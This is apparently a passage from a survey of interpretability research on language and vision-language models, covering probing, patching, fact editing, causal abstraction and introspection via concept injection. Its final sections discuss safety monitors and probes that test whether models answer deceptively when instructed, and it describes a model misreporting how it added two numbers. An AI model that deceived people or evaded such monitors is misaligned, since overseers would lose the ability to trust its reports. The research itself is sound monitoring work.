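Probes on the last layer partly recovered the nesting depth, which is the number of brackets currently open (correlation with the true values 0.67), and the distance between brackets in the nested structure (correlation 0.35). Removing the eight directions that best encoded distance lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. But blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 points on brackets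 at least ten positions apart, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by 1.4.

In the patching experiment, Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket. They then restored the closing position's original vector at one of five points in the network. This never corrected the answer at any point up to the end of the first layer, but always did after the second layer's attention.

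The perfect score after the second layer's attention follows from the design, because no attention step remains and the vector at the closing position fully determines the answer there. The paper's appendix calls the score "an architectural identity". The failure at earlier points is more informative, because it shows that the type of the opening bracket had not yet reached the closing position. That result could have been different, since another model, trained from a different random start, learned to retrieve the bracket in its first layer.

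I think the conclusion that the model doesn't use depth and distance goes too far. The researchers found the directions in the last layer and appear to have removed them there, after attention had already retrieved the bracket. The model may have needed the information earlier, to decide where to attend. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the queries and keys of the second attention step, attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the drop may be general damage. Still, the test suggests that the model used these directions before the point where the first test removed them.

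The same design gave similar results on template sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of four training runs, blocking the attention link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, some of the information also travelled through the first layer.

Sharma and colleagues note that both tasks depend on retrieving a single token, and that probes and interventions might disagree less when a model has to combine several pieces of information. But the two also disagreed on counting, which is such a task. Larger models can also show a mismatch. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained probes to predict the kind of event that would come next in a story the model was writing. The probes worked better on Gemma-4-31B than on OLMo-3.1-32B. But in a small pilot, adding a probe's direction to the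 activations changed the mix of events as intended only in OLMo. Gemma might have responded if the direction had been added at a different strength or layer.

### Tracing facts and editing them

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for where a language model stores a fact. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original state at one position and layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Restoring the feed-forward output in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, had a large effect. They concluded that these layers store facts about the subject.

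They tested this by changing weights instead of activations. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory that turns a key k, computed from the subject, into a value v. To make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, for example, ROME adds a matrix Δ such that the key k* for Macron produces a new value v*. The simplest such matrix is

```
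Δ = (v* − W·k*) · k*ᵀ / ‖k*‖²
```

because (W + Δ)·k* is then exactly v*. ROME's own formula also limits the effect on other keys. In GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts around the 18th of 48 layers. This roughly matched the causal traces, so Meng and colleagues took it as confirmation.

Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, argued that a successful edit at the traced layer is weak evidence for causal tracing, because it doesn't show that edits work better where the trace is stronger, that an edit has to be made there, or that no other layer would be better. When they compared layers, they found that causal tracing didn't predict which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked well far from the layers it had identified.

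One likely reason is that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where restoring an existing state brings back the answer. Editing works wherever new information can still affect the answer, which should include many layers before attention copies the subject's information to the last position. Neither experiment requires the information to be in a single place, though the word "stored" suggests one.

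*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also questioned what the edits change. It found that many traces lack the pattern Meng and colleagues described, and that ROME's edits were much less successful when the test reversed the statement or replaced a word with a synonym. If the edited model really represented Rome as the capital of Canada, the change should show up in these cases too. The study concludes that ROME edits an association between particular tokens.

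Causal tracing nevertheless remained in use. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), for example, used it to choose which layer of a two-layer model to edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also tested edits at different layers instead of relying on the trace alone.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can also test whether a network carries out a particular procedure. In the matching task described earlier, B1 records whether two shapes match, B2 records whether two faces match, and the answer C is 1 if B1 equals B2. An interchange intervention runs this procedure on a base input but gives one variable its value from a source input. In the example below, 0 and 1 stand for different shapes or expressions.

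| Run | Shapes | Faces | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base, with B2 from the source | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We run the same test on a network by transplanting only the activations that supposedly encode B2 and checking whether the answer becomes 1. Neither input produces 1 by itself, and replacing the whole layer would give the source's answer, 0. An answer of 1 is therefore good evidence that the transplanted activations encode the comparison of the faces separately from the comparison of the shapes.

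Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer the procedure predicts. If interventions on the network always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the procedure, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

In a network trained on this task, Geiger and colleagues report, the procedure appeared only after a rotation of the activations. A method called distributed alignment search finds the rotation by training. It adjusts a matrix P, whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, until the patch

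```
h_new = h(base) + P·Pᵀ·(h(source) − h(base))
```

produces the answers that the procedure predicts. The patch copies only the part of the state that lies along P and leaves the rest unchanged.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to each layer of a three-layer network trained on the matching task. Accuracy for the two comparisons was considerably lower in the third layer than in the first two. This suggests that the network has combined the comparisons by the third layer and no longer holds them separately, but the result depends on which patches the method allows. There are two reasons to be careful with patches chosen by training.

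### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can change the answer through a part of the state that the network doesn't normally use for the task. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the later layers use only the second. The source's activation is (1, 0) and the base's is (−1, 0). The two inputs differ only in the first number, which has no effect on the output. The second number could affect the output, but it is 0 for both inputs.

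Now we patch along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's component along v is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patched activation is

```
(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)
```

The second number is now 1, so the output changes. Replacing the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. The patch switches on the second number because the inputs differ in the first, although neither input switches on the second by itself.

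Feed-forward layers offer many such opportunities. Their inner activations are usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions can vary without affecting what the layer adds to the stream. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks, and they consider patches there less prone to the problem.

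"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" suggests that dormant pathways, which can affect the output but are normally inactive, explain why facts can be edited at so many layers. An edit by a method like ROME is approximately equivalent to a patch along one direction in a feed-forward layer, so it can succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues had defined an illusion too broadly, because the definition would also cover intuitively good explanations. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the patches.

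We can describe the same activation in different ways, which is part of the difficulty. In the example with two numbers, we can use the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as axes. Switching from base to source changes the activation along both axes, and each affects the output, but their effects cancel. The network then has two active pathways that oppose each other, instead of the single dormant pathway in the original description. Makelov and colleagues also mention the description with two pathways, but they doubt that networks really use such pairs, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain one.

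Tanyel and Ayvaz show more generally that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the example, the effects of +1 and −1 cancel. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining part has an opposing effect.

Training tends to find such parts because it usually rewards a larger effect. On the film reviews, a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The researchers report that, in fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the entire input.

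Patching along learned directions also had significant effects at many places in the network where replacing the whole state did not. A researcher who looked only at the learned patch might conclude that the network uses a variable at a layer where it normally does not. Comparing the learned patch with a whole-state patch at the same place guards against this mistake. That comparison can also mislead, because other positions may counteract a patch at a single position. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also replace the state at each place together with one other part of the same layer, and use the larger effect.

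### Mappings that make any procedure fit

Distributed alignment search assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if we allow any reversible function, including nonlinear ones. They proved that we can then find a perfect match between any procedure and any network that both solve the same task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
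- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output can be produced by some state.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are suitably ordered, for the procedure to fit into it.

The proof relies on every input having its own state. A sufficiently flexible function can therefore identify the input from the state and look up the value that the procedure would give each variable. When we change a variable, the function can return a new state that leads to the output the procedure would then produce. The mapping then contains the procedure's steps, so the network does not have to carry them out.

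Sutter and colleagues confirmed in experiments that training can find such mappings. With nonlinear mappings, they reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben, using Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. In the network trained on the matching task, accuracy no longer dropped in the third layer and was almost perfect at every layer. The stage at which the comparisons seemed to end therefore depended on the restriction to rotations.

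Powerful probes have the same problem, and an intervention doesn't solve it. Restricting the method to linear mappings is an assumption about the network, as it is with linear probes. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They found that the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training at about the same time as a Pythia model learned the task. This suggests that linear mappings more closely track what the model has learned, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

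Geiger and colleagues accept the proof but still count a match under any mapping as a minimal form of implementation. Such a match shows how to control the network in terms of the procedure, even if the required interventions are complicated. But they argue that not every such match is a good explanation. If a child judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly by comparing the two items in each pair, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. An explanation of a network should let us make similar predictions about inputs that weren't used to find the mapping.

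When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues, however, cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear mappings helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on changed versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Testing the mappings for different layers on new inputs would be a firmer basis for comparing stages than testing them on familiar ones.

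## What the model can report

When Parvizi and colleagues stimulated face-selective areas in a patient's brain, the patient could say how the face in front of him had changed. A language model can also answer questions about its internal states. If its answer depends on a state, that state was available for report. But a model learns from text in which people often describe their thoughts, so it can produce a plausible description that has no connection to its activations. To check for a connection, a researcher needs to know what the internal state is, and one way to know is to insert a chosen state into the model.

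### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) steered Anthropic's Claude models with vectors for particular words. To get the vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. He applied the vector at one layer and tried several strengths.

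The experimenters told the model in the prompt that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. When the injected vector represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected an injected thought related to loudness or shouting.

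An answer counted as a success only if the model had claimed to detect something by the time it named the concept. If a vector for bread only makes the word "bread" more likely, a model asked what it is thinking about might write "I am thinking about bread" without any earlier step that registered the state. It is harder to see why the vector would make the model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects anything.

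The model might report an injected thought only because the vector makes it agree with everything. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 other questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 trials, about as often as before.

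### Rates by model and depth

Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models did worse. Two studies repeated the test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Google's Gemma 3 27B.

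| Model | Claims to detect a thought | Also names the concept | Claims without an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% (L80) to 53.9% (L30) | 1.3% (L80) to 13.9% (L70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% (L70) to 31.7% (L30) | 0.7% (L80) to 12.9% (L30) | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% (layer 37 of 62) | 4.6% (layer 37 of 62) | 0% |

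The rates are not directly comparable because Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several strengths and left out incoherent answers, while the figures for Gemma come from a strength below its best. The labels L20 to L90 mark the depth of the injection. Whether these numbers are layers or percentages, L30 lies in the first third of both networks, much earlier than the best layer in Claude.

The best layer for injecting a vector can also differ between self-reports within one model. In another of Lindsey's tests, the researcher wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it more often claimed to have meant it if the researcher had injected the vector for "bread" before the word appeared. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect, so the answer seems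 to depend on what the model was representing before the word appeared. The injection had the most effect slightly past the middle of the network, and it had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts.

These depths do not show where the model forms its report. A vector added at layer 20 changes the input to every later layer, so the best depth for an injection may be well before the layers that respond to it. Lindsey also computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so a peak could reflect how well that layer represents the concept.

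To find which layers respond, Macar and colleagues injected vectors at 60 percent of Gemma's depth and found that feed-forward layers at about 70 percent were necessary and sufficient for detection. According to their analysis, some features respond to the injected vector and suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers, so in Gemma, reporting that a concept was injected and reporting which one it was depend on different stages.

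### Detecting a disturbance without recognising it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model detects that something has disturbed its processing without having access to the content, and then guesses what it is. When Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 75 percent of cases, whatever concept had been injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". On their account, the guess is sometimes correct because the injected vector makes the right word more likely as the model writes.

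The wrong guesses are weak evidence for this, because they come only from trials in which the content failed to reach the answer. Other tests are more informative:

- The researchers made the injected word appear in the model's own reply before the question. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. At L35 in Qwen, for example, naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at L35.
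- When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, detection in Qwen hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at L50 and deeper.

The last result does not hold for injections between L20 and L40, where stopping the injection early did not significantly reduce mentions of the right concept. At those depths, the traces the injection left in the prompt's activations were enough to produce the concept's name. Lederman and Mahowald point out that such traces could influence the answer without the model recognising them, but their experiment does not rule out recognition.

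*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) shows that a model can report something about an injection without naming its content. Researchers injected a vector for a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. Three models chose the right position more often than the 10 percent expected from guessing. They did poorly when the concept's word appeared at the position instead of an injection, so the word's presence in the text does not explain the result.

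A model shows that it can report a layer's content only if it names the content and the name changes when the content does. Claiming to detect something is therefore not enough.

### Dependence on the prompt and on training

Much of the evidence comes from prompts that describe injected thoughts to the model. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had detected the injected concept.

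Injections can also produce false claims. With a strong injection at L30, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16 percent of coherent answers, it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other depths, it answered "yes" as often to questions about another model as to questions about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald do not count those answers as evidence of introspection. At L30, however, Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made any of the false claims, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions can't explain the whole effect.

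Macar and colleagues varied the prompt for Gemma and a Qwen model. With three versions, the models made no false claims and detected injections at a moderate rate. One of these versions described injections as rare and included a request for caution. When the prompt did not mention injections, both models detected fewer of them and made more false claims. The result holds under some changes of wording, but it does not show that models monitor themselves without being asked.

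Training also affects how accurately a model reports injected thoughts. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not one had been injected. The trained model made no false reports but missed most injections. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, trained on the task, could name injected concepts that were not used in its training.

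A model's denial that it detected an injection is hard to interpret, because its middle layers may still register a disturbance. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to the layers after the injection in trials where Qwen and Llama said they detected nothing. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers reversed this increase. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections lowered the ratio instead.

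### The attention heads that carry a report

Gurnee and colleagues studied how an injected concept reaches the answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added a Jacobian lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the user's message. The model's reply apparently began with a prewritten claim to have detected a thought, so the test measured only whether Claude could name the injected concept, not detect it. Claude named the concept in most trials, and "lightning" did not appear elsewhere in the reply.

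To find the attention heads that carry the concept from the user's message to the reply, the researchers examined the model's weights. If W is the matrix that a head applies to what it transmits, and v is the lens's direction for a word, they asked two questions:

```
gain:          is W·v longer than it is for a random direction?
preservation:  is W·v closer to v than to other words' directions?
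```

The 1 percent of heads in the workspace layers that did best on both measures were mostly in the first half of those layers. Setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the rate at which Claude named the injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it.

Some heads had to carry the concept, so we would expect removing the right ones to prevent the report. But the researchers chose the heads from their weights alone, without using the report test. The damage was also fairly specific, since removing these heads changed the most likely next word in ordinary text at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

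The part of a concept's representation that the lens can read had a disproportionate effect on two-step questions, and it matters even more for reports. Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the readable part for that of another item moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when swapping the rest of the representation at equal strength. The method partly guarantees this result, since the lens picks out directions that affect what the model writes.

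### One passage, different representations

The language swap from the first section tests whether all responses depend on the same state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage followed by one of several tasks. The researchers replaced the lens's direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
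| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap in nearly every trial, while the swap had little effect on the last two tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so its presence there did not indicate which tasks the model used it for.

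If the model relied on a single state to identify the passage's language, replacing that state should have affected every task. The swap did not change the continuation, which must therefore have drawn on something else, possibly the activations at the Spanish words, which the swap left alone. The model could have used those activations to name the language too, but its answer followed the swapped direction. So the two responses depend on different states, though these may differ only in their position in the text and not in the kind of representation. Similarly, the patient D.F. could post a card through a slot whose orientation she could not report.

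The character-counting task avoids the limit on positions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens's directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties at every position. When asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 65 instead of 46, and when asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "S" instead of "F". But it still broke lines at the original width. The lens showed almost no numbers while the model was only continuing the text, so the swap had little to replace. The numbers appeared once a question required them, so whether the count is available to report depends on the question as well as on the layer.

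The layers that matter can also depend on what the model has to do with a concept. In one example, Claude needed the lens's directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but not to name it, which required the directions in later layers.

### How a model says it adds

A model can give the right answer and still misdescribe how it got there. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

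The model's answer is wrong as a description of the traced computation. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. However, the traced pathways come from a simplified stand-in for the model, so they may leave something out. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who asks how to get 95 may well want the school method.

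People make similar mistakes. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had influenced them.

In the arithmetic problem discussed earlier, the Jacobian lens showed Claude Opus 4.5's intermediate results, such as 21 and 42. A model might be able to report these numbers because they have names. A rough estimate of a sum's size has no obvious name, and neither does the process that combines it with a last digit. So even if a model reports an intermediate result correctly, that is little reason to trust its account of how it computed the result. A researcher could test such an account by disabling the last-digit pathway and asking the model again how it computed the sum. If the model still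 described carrying the 1, its explanation would not depend on the pathway that produces the digit.

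## Applied systems: image questions and safety monitors

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. Usually, an image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a small connector converts these into the format of token embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the question and generates the answer. Developers often take the encoder from an earlier project, so researchers can test the same encoder with and without the language model.

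### Accuracy at each stage

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, attached four image encoders to the language model Vicuna without changing the encoders. In three of their tasks, a dot marks a point in one image, four lettered dots mark points in a second image, and the model has to name the letter that matches. To test an encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector at the reference dot with its vectors at the other four:

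```
answer = the letter k with the highest cos(x_ref, x_k)
```

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
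| Say which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

The full model did little better with the image than without it. It also chose each letter about as often as it did for a blank image, so its answers probably came mostly from the language model's biases.

The information was still present after the connector and through most of the language model's layers, where the same comparison of vectors still worked. For two tasks, the comparison worked much less well in the last layer. Fu and colleagues then trained one part at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connector. They conclude that the language model fails to use what the encoder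 provides.

The comparison is not entirely fair because the full model has more to do. When the researchers test the encoder, they tell the program where the dots are and to compare the vectors there. The full model has to find the dots, read the letters and work out from the question what to compare. After training, the language model paid more attention to the dots and letters, particularly in layers 4 to 6, so it may originally have had trouble finding the right patches. That would still be a failure to use the encoder's output, but a more specific one. The training result also shows only where a repair is easiest, which, as with edited facts, is not necessarily where the fault lies.

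### When the final answer is better than the probe

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes on the output of each part and compared them with the written answer. These are their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, in percent:

| Task | Encoder, probe | Connector, probe | Language model, probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a common object | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
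| Name a breed of dog or species of bird | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Count one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The first three rows fit Fu and colleagues' conclusion. For breeds and species, Chandhok and colleagues blame the joint training of the connector and the language model, since only 0.17 percent of LLaVA's training examples were about dog breeds.

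The last row shows the opposite pattern, with the written answer reaching 74 percent when the language model had 13 billion parameters. Chandhok and colleagues infer that the encoder loses information about the arrangement of objects. But the language model receives the image only through the encoder, so by the data-processing inequality, any information it has about the image must have been in the encoder's output. A language model without the image scored 25.6 percent, so guessing from the question does not explain the result.

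A simpler explanation for the probe's failure may be that it was never given the question. Suppose an image shows a dog to the left of a bench. The correct answer is "left" if the question is about the dog and "right" if it is about the bench. Unless the questions are always about the same object, a perfect probe on the image could detect that the objects are side by side but would have to guess between left and right. It would score 50 percent, and every encoder in the study scored between 47 and 50.5. The researchers also averaged the vectors of all patches before applying the probe, which removes much of the information about where each object is. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) avoids this second problem with a small convolutional probe that keeps the patches in place.

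The connector and the language model can also improve what they receive. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined the vectors that later tokens retrieve from the image through attention. In LLaVA-OneVision, the best of these vectors matched parts of similar objects with a score of 46.1, compared with 36.9 for the vectors that entered the language model. The 46.1 is the highest score across many layers and attention heads, so some of the gain may come from selection. The vectors outlined objects best at layers 14 and 15, and much less well in later layers. The image comes before the question in the input, so the question cannot have influenced these vectors.

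Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disabled parts of the attention in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for image vectors that contained less context. Some of the visual processing therefore happens in the language model, not only in the image encoder.

### Failing to see and failing to use

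A wrong count could mean that the model missed an object or that it ignored one it had detected. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately for black stones on a 19 × 19 board. A probe decides for each of the 361 patches whether it contains a stone, and the sum of its decisions is the hidden number N_H. With N_G for the true number and N_P for the model's answer,

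```
vision gap   = |N_H − N_G|
language gap = |N_H − N_P|
```

If an image shows 30 stones, and the probe finds 29 but the model answers 24, then the vision gap is 1 and the language gap is 5. The researcher, not the network, adds up what the probe finds, so a small vision gap shows that the probe can detect the stones but doesn't show that the network has counted them anywhere.

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (June 2026) used pictures in which the true count differs from the familiar one, such as an animal with an extra leg. The researchers trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer at the last token of the prompt, then looked at cases where a Qwen model gave the familiar number. In 49.8 percent of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5 percent for the 7-billion one, a probe on some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50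 percent before the familiar number overtook it. In those cases the network apparently did have the true count, although the criterion is generous because one suitable layer is enough. Even so, it leaves between a third and a half of the errors unexplained, and some of those could be failures to detect the true count.

It also matters whether the language model has a word for what an image shows. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching task with things that have common names and things that do not. The results are percentages for Qwen3-VL-8B, and guessing would give 25%.

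| What the model has to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparison of vectors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part with a name, such as a pedal | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Part without a name | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shape | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Invented squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity's face | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown face | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

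Written reasoning nearly closed the gap between the model's answers and its vectors for parts with names, but it made the answers much worse for squiggles, because the model described each squiggle in words that did not fit. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that the model turns the images into labels and compares the labels. The evidence for this is weaker with faces, where the gap in this model was about the same for celebrities (7.6 points) and strangers (8.4 points).

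To test the explanation, researchers taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, and accuracy rose. Training directly on the matching task raised it further, although the logit lens then showed fewer distinct words at the image's positions. The later layers can therefore use a visual state through a name, but they can also learn another way to use it.

Unlike these studies, *See, Think, Use* (2026) doesn't need access to activations. It prompts the model to draw a box around every relevant object, then changes the image and checks whether the answer changes along with the boxes. If a model boxes three cups in one picture and four in the next but answers "three" both times, it has detected the fourth cup but not used it in its answer. A missing box is less conclusive, since drawing boxes is itself a response and could fail even if the encoder registered the cup.

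Interventions provide further evidence that models can fail to use visual information they have. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, identified the image regions that deep layers attend to and masked other parts of the image. This raised accuracy in four families of models without additional training. The models evidently had access to the relevant region, but masking also removes distractions, which might help a model that had seen the whole image poorly.

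However, the problem is sometimes in the encoder. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) selected 83 images that had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL's answers. Probes on the encoders of six models did worse on these images than on a control set, where they scored 0.86 to 0.91. For such images, making better use of the encoder's output may not help much.

### A probe that finds the treatment

A probe can succeed at every one of these stages and still track the wrong thing in the world. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed models for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a random scan with the condition scores higher than a random scan without it. (This is the same calculation as choice probability.)

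Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a drainage tube that is visible on the scan. For the medical model Lingshu, the probe's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.598 when the researchers kept only patients without a drain. A monitor built on this probe would work best for patients who had already been diagnosed. However, the set without drains contained only 92 scans, and a model had labelled the drains. On another collection of scans, which the paper treats as the decisive test, the AUC was 0.851, so drains probably don't fully explain the probe's performance.

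The same problem arises when researchers try to predict a model's mistakes. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trained probes on a model's image encoder to detect counting errors. The probes scored well, but most likely by recognising crowded images, which the encoder represents differently and on which the model makes more errors. The paper also trained separate probes for the true count and for the count the model will give, a useful distinction for safety monitors.

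### Probes for truth and deception

Suppose a probe at layer 20 is meant to warn of lies. It might track words that tend to accompany lies, the model's assessment that a statement is false, or the answer the model is about to give. These occur together in ordinary data, so a researcher needs examples in which they differ to tell which one the probe tracks.

Long and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions*, told models to judge factual statements either truthfully or deceptively:

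| Statement | Instruction | Is it true? | Instructed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Answer truthfully | Yes | True |
| Paris is in Spain | Answer truthfully | No | False |
| Paris is in France | Answer deceptively | Yes | False |
| Paris is in Spain | Answer deceptively | No | True |

Linear probes could predict the instructed answer under both instructions and under a neutral one. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports that their accuracy peaked near the middle of each model, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

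A separate probe for each instruction needs only the truth of the statement, so its success doesn't show that the model has settled on a false answer by that point. In the deceptive condition, the instructed answer is the opposite of the truth, and a linear probe can learn that by reversing the signs of its weights. A single probe for both conditions would be a better test. The instructed answer is "True" if the statement is true and the instruction honest, or if the statement is false and the instruction deceptive. This has the same form as the matching problem that no weighted sum can solve. If one linear probe succeeded in both conditions, the network must already have combined the statement with the instruction.

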